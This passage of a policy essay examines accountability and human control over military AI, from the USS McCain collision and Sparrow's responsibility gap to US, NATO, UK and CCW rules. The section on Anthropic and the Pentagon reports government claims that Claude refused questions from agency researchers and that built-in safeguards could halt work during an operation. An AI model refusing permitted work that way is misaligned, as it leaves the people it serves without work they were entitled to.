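The Navy charged the captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, with negligent homicide. He pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of dereliction of duty, received a reprimand and agreed to retire. A chief petty officer responsible for training sailors on the steering controls also pleaded guilty, and a judge reduced his rank. After this and another fatal collision that summer, the Navy dismissed several senior officers, including the admiral who commanded the Seventh Fleet.

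ProPublica reported in 2019 that nobody responsible for developing or deploying the technology had faced any known consequences. The Navy meanwhile committed nearly half a billion dollars to building a modified version of it and installing it on destroyers, but decided to replace the touchscreen throttles with physical ones.

Madeleine Elish calls a person in this kind of position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technological system and the people who designed, bought and deployed it.

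The captain fits the description only in part. He controlled who stood watch, and he delayed calling extra crew to the bridge although several of his officers had advised doing so earlier. But he had not designed the screen, and he did not understand the mode he had chosen. The NTSB mainly blamed the Navy's poor oversight of the ship, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The punishment went beyond the nearest operator and up the chain of command as far as an admiral, but it did not reach the designers and buyers.

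American railway rules show one way to pay attention to those people. Designers of certain automatic braking systems must allow for a train driver's limited capacity to process information and expectation of "consistent relationships between actions and results", which the McCain's helmsman lost. Crootof and colleagues offer these rules as a model because the rules regulate the machine and its operator together.

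An article on AIhub adds that operators, besides taking blame, keep correcting small failures that would otherwise become large ones, and the system then gets the credit for being reliable. The captain's use of manual mode was a correction of this kind. If the ship had reached Singapore safely, the voyage would have looked like another success for the new equipment.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

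After the McCain collision, investigators could find people who had done something wrong, even if they disagreed about the shares. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody might fairly bear the blame for what an autonomous weapon does. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An army can wage war justly only if someone is justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
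2. A sufficiently autonomous weapon will sometimes kill people whom nobody chose, for reasons nobody could predict.
3. Its programmers are not responsible if they warned the buyer of this possibility, or if the weapon learned to behave in ways beyond their control.
4. The commander who sends it out is not responsible, because the commander does not control which targets it chooses.
5. The weapon itself is not responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can really punish it.
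6. Nobody is therefore responsible for such deaths, and it is wrong to use the weapon.

Sparrow distinguishes autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets, from artillery, which can miss a target that a person chose. This is his answer to the objection to premise 4 that gunners are responsible for firing a shell even though they can't control exactly where it will land. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act for themselves to some extent but cannot bear full responsibility for what they do.

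Many military lawyers would use command responsibility to decide who counts as the human in the loop. Under Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, commanders must prevent and punish violations by people under their control. Superiors are responsible if they had information pointing to a coming violation and failed to take all feasible measures to prevent it. If the weapon is treated as a subordinate, a commander who knows that it misidentifies ambulances as lorries and still deploys it is responsible when it hits an ambulance.

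This reply faces several objections. The doctrine makes a superior answer for someone else's crime, but Human Rights Watch has pointed out that a machine has no intent and so cannot commit one. The doctrine also requires commanders to punish offenders, and a commander cannot punish a machine. Finally, liability depends on what the commander had reason to know. The Australian commander at 02:47 could not fully audit the recommendation, so a state could reduce its commanders' liability by telling them less about their software.

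A simpler reply, which does not involve a subordinate, is that somebody who launches a weapon without knowing whether it can tell soldiers from civilians is reckless, just like somebody who fires blindly into a village. This closes much of the gap, because a commander who could have asked cannot use ignorance as an excuse. It does not cover cases in which everyone took reasonable care. If a weapon attacks the wrong target in 1 percent of uses and an army uses it 1,000 times, about ten attacks will go wrong even if no operator was careless.

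Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that the crucial question about such weapons is whether they distribute risk fairly, rather than who is responsible. On that view, the people to examine are those who decided that 1 percent was acceptable, such as the minister, the buyer and the tester. Premise 2 is right that nobody chose the ten victims, but their deaths were still foreseeable, because these people had accepted that there would be some.

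Premise 1 is also open to doubt. Some accidents in war are nobody's fault, and few people think it is wrong to use aircraft because an engine may fail over a town. Sparrow can reply that an engine failure is not a decision to attack. His argument is strongest against weapons that choose targets in ways nobody can estimate beforehand. It is much weaker against a well-tested weapon in a narrow role, though victims may still find no individual whom a court could convict. Crootof has proposed making states pay for serious harm of this sort whether or not anyone committed a crime.

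### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Under Sparrow's third premise, a programmer who warns the buyer is not responsible. Anthropic wanted to go further than a warning and forbid certain uses of its Claude models. The Pentagon began using the models in 2024, and in early 2026 the two sides disagreed over whether the company could set such limits.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explained why Anthropic, the company he heads, excluded two uses, mass surveillance inside the United States and fully autonomous weapons. On weapons, he wrote that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough", and that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to help improve the systems. On surveillance, he argued that the law has not caught up with the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing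 without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

Amodei accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that it could choose another supplier. He said the exclusions had not, to his knowledge, slowed the military's use of Claude.

Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use the models "for any lawful purpose". NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for the two purposes Anthropic excluded. President Trump accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the government by dictating military policy. Judging by these statements, the two sides disagreed more about who could rule out particular uses than about what the military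 would do.

The government made a fuller case in court. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the Pentagon relied on two pieces of evidence: Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and the company had claimed that an operation under consideration would breach its terms of use. Officials feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The second piece of evidence is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations", unless the two sides mean different things by an objection.

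The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. It also argued that a supplier that can withhold or alter vital technology creates a risk even if it means no harm.

The strength of this argument depends on where the supplier puts its limits. Fortune reports that Anthropic had them both in its contracts and in safeguards built into the models. A commander's staff can read a contract before an operation and find another tool, but a built-in safeguard takes effect during the operation, and the engineers who designed it cannot know the circumstances. If the model refuses to analyse an image while troops are under fire, a decision made months earlier stops the work and nobody on the spot can reverse it. The government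 is right to worry about that, but Anthropic can reply that it would have no practical way to see a breach of contract on a secret network.

Anthropic knows more than a general does about how often its models fail, so it has good grounds to say that a product is unfit for a weapon. It knows less about the enemy or the operation, so its expertise does not justify a say over a particular strike. Expertise does not settle the dispute over surveillance either, which is about what a government should be allowed to do to its citizens. In that dispute, Anthropic is like any company that declines to sell something for a lawful use it thinks wrong. A law on buying personal data would settle the matter for all suppliers.

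Amodei also called two of the Pentagon's threats contradictory, because one would label Anthropic a security risk and the other would treat Claude as essential to national security. They aren't necessarily contradictory, since a department may consider a supplier a risk because it depends on that supplier and can't control it. But that is true of many suppliers, and it doesn't show that cutting Anthropic off was a reasonable response.

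On 27 February and 3 March 2026, the administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. These steps went well beyond choosing another supplier. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California calls the government's record for its actions "slim". In August the court found one designation unlawful, partly because it punished the company for speaking publicly.

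On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

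By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. The majority found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. This reasoning could apply to almost any company that supplies trained models, since each decides in training how its model will behave. Anthropic made a similar complaint on 13 October, when it asked the full court to rehear the case and argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

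On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thought it would probably grant one. The judges are deciding only what the government may do to a supplier that sets limits, not whether suppliers should set them.

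Engineers' influence over military use is also distinct from their company's. In February, more than 100 Google workers asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for similar limits on military use of its Gemini models, Fortune reports. They could ask because they knew who the customer was, whereas the people who labelled images for Maven apparently did not.

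## What official rules require, and of whom

The two exclusions Anthropic wanted would have added to rules that governments have written for themselves. Most of these rules call for human "judgment", "involvement", "interaction" or "control", usually qualified by "appropriate", and don't mention the loop. One can compare them by whom they name, which decision they cover, how good the person's involvement must be, and what follows if it is missing.

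### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The main American text is the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems. It requires weapons that "allow" commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The duty therefore falls on whoever designs the weapon. If a commander approves every suggested attack unread, the weapon still complies as long as the commander could have read them. A separate Department of Defense rule requires the people who use the weapon to act "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

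Neither rule requires a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, "contrary to a number of news reports". Human judgment over the use of force means that people take part in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not that they control it manually. An officer who decides at noon to send out a drone that will pick its own target at four o'clock may have exercised all the judgment the directive requires. The briefing quotes a 2018 government paper, which explains that the directive calls for "appropriate" judgment because there is no "one-size-fits-all level of human judgment". The right level differs between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

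A flexible word makes sense here because a gun that has seconds to stop a mortar shell and a drone that searches a town for one man shouldn't be under the same rule. But the directive also requires the length and area of an attack to match what the commander intends, so a drone may search for thirty days if the commander wants it to. Apart from the law of war, little in the directive limits how much an order may leave open.

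The definition of an "unintended engagement" has a similar gap. It covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. If outdated records lead an officer to attack a school that used to be a barracks, the weapon hits the building the officer chose and has arguably worked as intended. The directive is mainly meant to stop machines from doing things people did not intend, and it does much less about intentions based on bad information.

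The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons is unusually detailed about upstream humans, the people whose choices shape a weapon before anyone uses it. The military services must certify that operators have had the necessary training, testers must try the weapon against an adversary who adapts, and lawyers must review it. Unless it falls into an exempt category, an autonomous weapon also needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Among other things, they must verify that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and they can refuse approval if it doesn't.

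It is hard to tell how much this review restrains anyone. The deputy secretary can waive it "in cases of urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019, seven years after the first directive, that no weapon had yet needed the review. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that required it, or perhaps the exemptions covered every weapon proposed. The statement is old, and DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* says the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive. Congress now gets more information than the public. According to the Congressional Research Service, the secretary must report to Congress every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notify it of any waiver or change to the directive.

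The directive covers weapon systems, so it leaves out software that only recommends targets to a person, as well as cyberspace capabilities. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that the whole chain of software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. A program like Maven might then have to pass the same tests as a missile. This would bring the review closer to the influential choices, but somebody would have to define where the chain begins, since weather forecasts and road maps also feed into a strike. For now, such software comes under the department's general AI principles of 2020, which require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

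### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, also requires the Pentagon to review the text every year after that. On 13 August, *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives from the Department of War (the Pentagon's secondary name), still showed the version of 25 January 2023. That was three weeks before the deadline, so the list doesn't show whether the department met it, and any account of what a revised directive requires would be a guess.

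The White House memorandum requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A person on the loop could meet that definition, but perhaps so could someone who learns of a wrongful strike afterwards and has the software corrected. The memorandum mentions human oversight only once, in a complaint that America's competitors show little regard for it. It is more exact about suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

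Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and Marine Corps veteran, objected in a letter to Hegseth a week after the order. Gallego (2026) credited the existing directive with keeping weapons within a set area, allowing people to stop them and making them hard to manipulate. He warned that a hurried rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. If an American weapon killed civilians in a country that hosts American forces, the host might restrict or withdraw access to its bases. An adversary could try to trigger such an accident by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. Gallego asked whether the department had assessed this risk, whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the group that develops these weapons had any staff working on civilian harm.

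*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an article in the Washington news outlet NOTUS, reports Gallego's broader fear that once AI takes humans out of the decision to kill, killing and going to war become easier. That fear would also apply to the 2023 directive, which already permits weapons that attack without further human input. A revision could do more damage by cutting the tests and reviews. Gallego had no draft to criticise, and the memorandum tells agencies both to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to test their systems rigorously.

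Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the study in which 9,000 people identified aircraft and had worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he and his colleagues had drafted the text to adapt to new technology, and that he trusted the military to put reliability first. He has an interest in defending his own work. His trust is also better founded for failures that hurt the army using the weapon than for those that hurt only people on the other side. Despite this trust, he wanted Congress to write the central role of humans into law.

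### The Senate's defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June. The draft would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). This is a stricter duty than designing weapons that allow such judgment, because the department would breach it if commanders approved attacks without reviewing them.

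The committee also listed what a system must have:

- supervision by human operators
- a way to intervene or end an attack
- fail-safes that make manual control possible
- adequate monitoring data for the people in charge
- records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets

NOTUS nevertheless objects that the bill doesn't explain what human judgment would look like. The list does help with information and authority, two of the four conditions of effective control, and the directive's training rules, already in force, help with competence. But the list sets no minimum time, so a base-defence gun could have everything on it and still give its operator only half a second to use the stop button.

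It is also unclear how the duty of supervision would apply to a drone whose radio link the enemy has jammed. If supervision had to last until impact, the bill would outlaw any drone that finishes an attack alone. Liang describes the committee as largely endorsing the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons, so the committee presumably meant a weaker requirement, such as supervision for as long as the link works. The duty to keep records is easier to apply. An investigator could use them to find out whether software had proposed a target, which the Pentagon said it could not determine for the 2024 strikes in Iraq. The department would also have to collect data on failures and near misses. Much of the testing would fall to an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds.

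The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. Congress had apparently not settled the final text by early December. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported then that the bill's support for a related plan to create an autonomous warfare command was in doubt. If Congress drops the human-judgment rules this year, they may well return. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, expects Senator Jack Reed to chair the Senate committee from January. Reed co-wrote the bill from which the Senate committee took most of these rules.

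### Where the phrase "in the loop" does appear

In June, a Pentagon official told NOTUS that, according to the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The phrase does not appear in the directive, which regulates weapons that attack without further human input. The official may have been describing practice, which the department can change without amending a rule.

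The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review uses the phrase, so the opposite claim, that it appears nowhere in Pentagon policy, is also wrong. The White House's 2024 framework uses it too, and prohibits removing the human from nuclear decisions.

Both texts are fairly exact about the decision, but they name nobody except the president and set no standard for how carefully the human must check anything. Both also require a human in the loop for decisions to end the use of nuclear weapons, where the default is dangerous instead of safe. If everyone does nothing, no missile is launched, but attacks already under way continue, because a machine may not call them off by itself. There may be a good reason for ruling out an automatic halt, since an enemy might find a way to fake the conditions that trigger it.

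The 2024 prohibition has probably lapsed. NSPM-11 rescinds that year's national security memorandum on AI "and associated guidance". *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, summarises the older memorandum as establishing governance frameworks, so the framework with the nuclear clause very likely counts as associated guidance. This doesn't show that anybody plans to automate a launch. The White House ordered a new governance policy and a classified annex, and either may contain a nuclear rule. The Nuclear Posture Review is policy that a later administration can replace. Congress made a more durable statement in the defence act for 2025, that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out the president's nuclear decisions, but it set no penalty.

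The Senate's bill for 2027 would go further and prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", as Liang reports. This would stop a computer from ordering a launch and, if read broadly, would also stop a president from consulting software that recommends one, even though a rule requiring a human in the loop would allow that consultation. The bill does not cover AI that helps choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand has proposed banning separately.

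The United States and China also affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They did not define control or agree on how to check it. Unlike the American formula, their statement does not mention the steps that inform the decision. It is mainly useful for diplomacy, because each government can now ask the other how it keeps the promise.

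The phrase "human in the loop" also appears in American targeting doctrine, which guides staff in choosing what to attack. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished revision of the doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. Its drafters apply the phrase to current systems, in which a human initiates actions. They envisage a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and think that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". The armed forces may therefore give up the practice that the phrase describes. The drafters also want "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but do not supply any.

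A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", but did not list these decisions. Without a list, the department could hand almost any decision to software and still keep the promise by no longer calling that decision critical.

### Britain and NATO

In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the British Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It accepted that this could mean supervising the system in real time or setting its limits beforehand. The policy can therefore be met whether a person is on the loop or out of it for each attack. The British minister who insisted on a human in the loop, and also on being able to take the human out when required, was consistent with this policy. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government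 to adopt an operational definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined.

NATO's members adopted six principles of responsible use in 2021. The principles cover all military AI, including software that recommends targets. They call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", "clear human responsibility", "appropriate human-machine interaction" and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Much of this resembles the Pentagon's principles of the previous year. The Pentagon wrote that its own personnel will exercise judgment and care, but the allies did not say who will. An alliance can hardly assign duties to the staff of thirty national armed forces, so each member has to specify this itself.

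The choice of noun matters. Someone who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on interacts with the machine and is involved in the attack, so NATO's "interaction" and the British "involvement" both fit. But that person exercises no judgment and controls nothing, so the American "judgment" and the campaigners' "control" don't fit. A British official could reply that this kind of involvement isn't appropriate in any context. That may be true, but ruling it out then depends on the word "appropriate", which isn't defined.

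### The talks in Geneva

Members of the CCW have argued over the same words for years, and decisions require every member's agreement. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles. Under one, humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another allows human-machine interaction to take various forms and happen "at various stages of the life cycle of a weapon". Programming is one of these stages, so a state could say that its engineers had supplied the interaction years before the war.

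In 2023 the members told their expert group to draw up elements of an instrument for the 2026 Review Conference, without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be. A 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Context-appropriate" was the British term, "judgement" the American one and "control" the campaigners'. Including all three made the text easier to accept as a draft, but it did not resolve whether a person who judged a situation hours before an attack still controls that attack.

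The conference opened on 16 November 2026 and ended early on Saturday the 21st, with two more years of talks planned. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries had pushed to adopt binding rules quickly, but arms producers including the United States, Israel and Russia opposed this. Members may now propose binding or non-binding rules.

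According to Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*, a newsletter that compiles press reports, the chair proposed a two-year mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol. Some countries rejected the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument. The United States had asked for five more years of work on a non-binding one. It got a shorter timetable than it wanted but avoided a commitment to a treaty. The wording still allows a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which produced a treaty. In Geneva, however, any member can still block the outcome.

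Reports differ on who resisted. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was deliberately stalling, while the American delegates looked for a text that everyone could accept. The Guardian also listed France, Germany, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. But at the start of the conference, NPR had counted France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Banner and Backbone gives both versions. France and Germany may have changed their positions during the week, or one of the reports may be wrong.

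The ICRC wanted states to draft binding rules within a year. It proposes to ban the use of autonomous weapons against people and to restrict their use to military objectives. The ban avoids much of the argument over wording because it depends on what the weapon attacks, not on how well someone has judged. An inspector could check whether a weapon's software includes people among its target types, but not whether a lorry targeted by a drone will have someone in it.

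The wording will also determine which weapons the rules cover. Mother Jones mentions drones in Ukraine whose software takes over for the last 500 metres. If the pilot has chosen the target by then, the software only steers, and rules for weapons that select and attack targets by themselves would not apply. The two-year delay may make no difference for drones like these, but it matters more if drones that choose their own targets spread in the meantime. Anna Hehir, the campaigner who reported on targeting quotas, expects them to, and points out that individuals and criminal groups can already buy or build such weapons.

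Countries that want stricter rules could also negotiate outside the CCW. The treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions were both negotiated that way, after CCW members had failed to agree on a ban. The United States, Russia and Israel have joined neither treaty. They would probably also stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, which would then bind its members but not the countries whose weapons prompted it.

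### What a government gains and loses by being vague

The table applies the four questions to the main texts. Its last column covers only the consequences each text itself provides, because the law of war applies in any case.

| Text | Person named | Decision covered | Quality required | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US weapons directive, 2023 | Commanders and operators | Use of force with autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Design must allow "appropriate" judgment | Senior officials can refuse approval, unless the deputy secretary waives the review |
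| Senate's defence bill for 2027 | Personnel, including commanders and operators | Use of force, and nuclear launch | Personnel must exercise "appropriate" judgment, with data and a way to stop the system | The Pentagon breaks the law and must record failures |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | The president and an unnamed human | Starting and ending nuclear use | None beyond being in the loop | Nothing specified |
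| British policy, 2022 | Nobody in particular | Identifying, selecting and attacking targets | Involvement that suits the context | No penalty |
| NATO principles, 2021 | Nobody in particular | All military uses of AI | "Appropriate" judgment, care and interaction | Left to each member |
| CCW guiding principles, 2019 | Humans in general | Use of weapons | Interaction that keeps the use lawful | Nothing specified |

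Vague wording lets a government apply one rule to very different weapons and sign a text with other governments that interpret it differently. It also keeps the rule usable when the technology changes. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that an AI policy may be out of date within six months. By publishing no figures, a government also avoids telling its enemies how many seconds its operators have to use their veto.

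In return, the American government gives up the means to hold others to the rule. If an American diplomat accuses another country of attacking without appropriate human judgment, that country can answer that it considers its own judgment appropriate. The American government has the same difficulty proving its own compliance, for instance to the members of Congress who asked whether a human had verified the target in Minab.

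A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the human operator and the chain of command. The Pentagon's own officers may therefore lose the most if "appropriate judgment" is left undefined. An officer who must answer for exercising it needs to know whether it means spending twenty seconds or half an hour on a decision, and may not find out until an inquiry afterwards.

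A government can keep the word "appropriate" in its rules and still be precise about each weapon. A single precise rule for all weapons would not be better. Requiring thirty seconds of thought for every target, for example, would allow far too long for an incoming rocket and far too little for a house, and many officers would stop thinking once the time was up. Instead, the officials who approve each weapon could write down who may stop which attack, how long they have and what they can see. Reviewers under the American directive already have to verify that a design allows appropriate judgment, which they can hardly do without forming a view on these points. Officials could keep the figures from an enemy and still give them to the crews who will use the weapon and the committees that oversee it.

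## Human needs, values and cultural differences in the guidelines

Governments often describe their approach to AI as "human-centred", but they can mean different humans. A system may suit its operators, so that they can work without exhaustion or needless mistakes. It may protect the people it affects, for instance by giving a driver at a checkpoint time to brake and a way to complain afterwards. Or it may follow a society's values, for instance by leaving every decision to kill to a person because most citizens want that. An official who sets how long an operator has to stop an attack must also decide whose interests the time limit should serve.

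Operators need more care than their distance from the fighting suggests. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, point out that drone pilots suffer from fatigue, emotional distress and cognitive overload, which slow their reactions and lead to errors. They watch people die on high-definition screens, sometimes from a building near their home. Psychologists use the term moral injury for the lasting distress of having done, or failed to prevent, something one believes to be wrong. Shorter shifts and better training help these crews and, by reducing errors, probably help the people on the ground too. But the interests of the two groups sometimes conflict.

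### A gun at the gate

Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, in *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, describe an imaginary base in a city. For months, attackers have driven cars full of explosives at its gate. The cars look like ordinary traffic until they accelerate. The base commander installs rapid-fire guns, which a guard can order to fire at a hostile vehicle inside a marked zone. Space is limited, so the guns may also hit innocent people.

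Suppose, with invented figures, that a car travelling at 15 metres a second crosses a 60-metre zone in 4 seconds. The guard needs 3 seconds to recognise an attack and give the order. A driver who has taken a wrong turn needs a warning light and 2 seconds to brake. That adds up to 5 seconds, so the commander can't provide both. If the guns fired without an order, the guard would be spared an awful decision and there would be time for the warning, but no person would judge whether the driver was hostile or confused. A 90-metre zone would allow 6 seconds, enough for both, but it might bring a bus stop within range.

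The parliament that sent the troops may insist that a person order every burst of fire, so that someone is accountable for it, even if soldiers die because of the delay. Residents of the city, who don't elect that parliament, may care more about compensation or may not want the guns there at all. "The values of society" can therefore refer to two different societies.

Heijnen and colleagues want armed forces to keep revising such systems in four connected cycles (governance, design, development and operation), so that lessons from one change the others. They accept that values differ between societies and change over time. A regular review might show that the guns keep hitting lost delivery drivers, but people would still have to decide how much risk soldiers should bear to spare one driver.

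### The argument from dignity

Texts that put the affected person first usually rely on dignity, the idea that every human being has equal worth that nobody may disregard. An argument in Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) runs roughly as follows:

1. Whoever decides to kill a person must be able to understand the value of that person's life.
2. A machine cannot understand it, because it is not a living being.
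3. A weapon that selects people by sensor data also reduces them to data points.
4. So a machine's decision to kill violates human dignity, even if it has assessed the target correctly.

Better accuracy would answer an objection about errors, but not this one. Premise 1 is the most debatable. An artillery shell doesn't understand anything either, and one could say that the gunner's understanding is enough. The dispute is then about how much the gunner, or the commander who launches a drone, may leave undecided.

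In *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations*, a collection of essays (Lucas, Syse and colleagues, 2023), the philosopher Leonard Kahn gives a different answer. He thinks that using an autonomous weapon in a just war shows basic respect for dignity if the attack is militarily necessary, distinguishes combatants from non-combatants, does not target non-combatants, and keeps incidental harm to them to a minimum. The machine must in effect act as a responsible soldier would, and Kahn leaves open whether any machine can.

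Kahn's test protects lives, but it doesn't address the objection to being picked out by a sensor at all. The Human Rights Watch argument also counts against much human approval, because a reviewer who spends 20 seconds checking that a name belongs to a man, as Israeli officers described, hardly considers the value of his life.

### What the texts require and who wrote them

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains the broadest idea of oversight. The 193 members of the UN's cultural and scientific organisation adopted it in November 2021, agreeing that "as a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". They also extended human oversight from individuals to "inclusive public oversight, as appropriate", which includes people outside the loop. For example, besides a border officer rejecting one alert, a parliament can ask why the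 agency set a threshold that flags thousands of innocent travellers.

The public can oversee only what it knows about, and the members accepted that openness may have to give way to security. They apply the recommendation voluntarily, and none of its eleven policy areas covers defence. The recommendation rules out AI for "mass surveillance purposes", but a government can agree to that and deny that its own programme is mass surveillance, as British ministers have done.

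UNESCO put a first draft online in 2020, received more than 800 responses and also held regional meetings. According to UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021), about 300 participants from 102 member states then negotiated the text, with the United States and the Holy See among the observers. The consultation was wide by diplomatic standards, but the members wrote in the preamble that poorer countries had been "underrepresented in the AI ethics debate".

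The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) deal only with armed forces. States at the 2024 summit in Seoul called for "appropriate human involvement". The Spanish hosts of the 2026 summit later summarised the Seoul principles on the REAIM website as ensuring "meaningful human control", a stronger demand. The 2026 text, *Pathways to Action*, begins with the benefits of military AI, which can "reduce the exposure of personnel to danger" and "improve the protection of civilians", two aims that conflict at the imaginary gate.

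Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that 35 of the 85 countries present immediately signed the 2026 text. They affirmed human responsibility over AI-powered weapons and encouraged states to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 countries, 28 of them European and four African. RSIS (2026), a Singapore institute, reports that more than 60 had endorsed the Seoul text, and that the new text omits three of the five core recommendations of REAIM's expert commission. The hosts had sought views more widely than this list suggests, through regional consultations that UNIDIR (2026) designed and ran for them in 2025.

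In its 2021 position paper on military AI, China appeals to the "common values of humanity" but also asks countries to observe national or regional ethical norms and to keep weapons under human control. In a 2022 paper for the CCW, China describes the autonomous weapons it considers unacceptable by five features: they are lethal, act without human control throughout, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and evolve by themselves. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, adding a stop button would be enough to exclude it.

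India and Japan wrote guidance for their own engineers and buyers. The Indian armed forces' October 2024 framework for trustworthy AI has five principles, and human control is not one of them. In June 2025, Japan's defence ministry published guidelines for research on AI equipment. The guidelines sort projects by risk and exclude lethal weapons that would operate with no human involvement.

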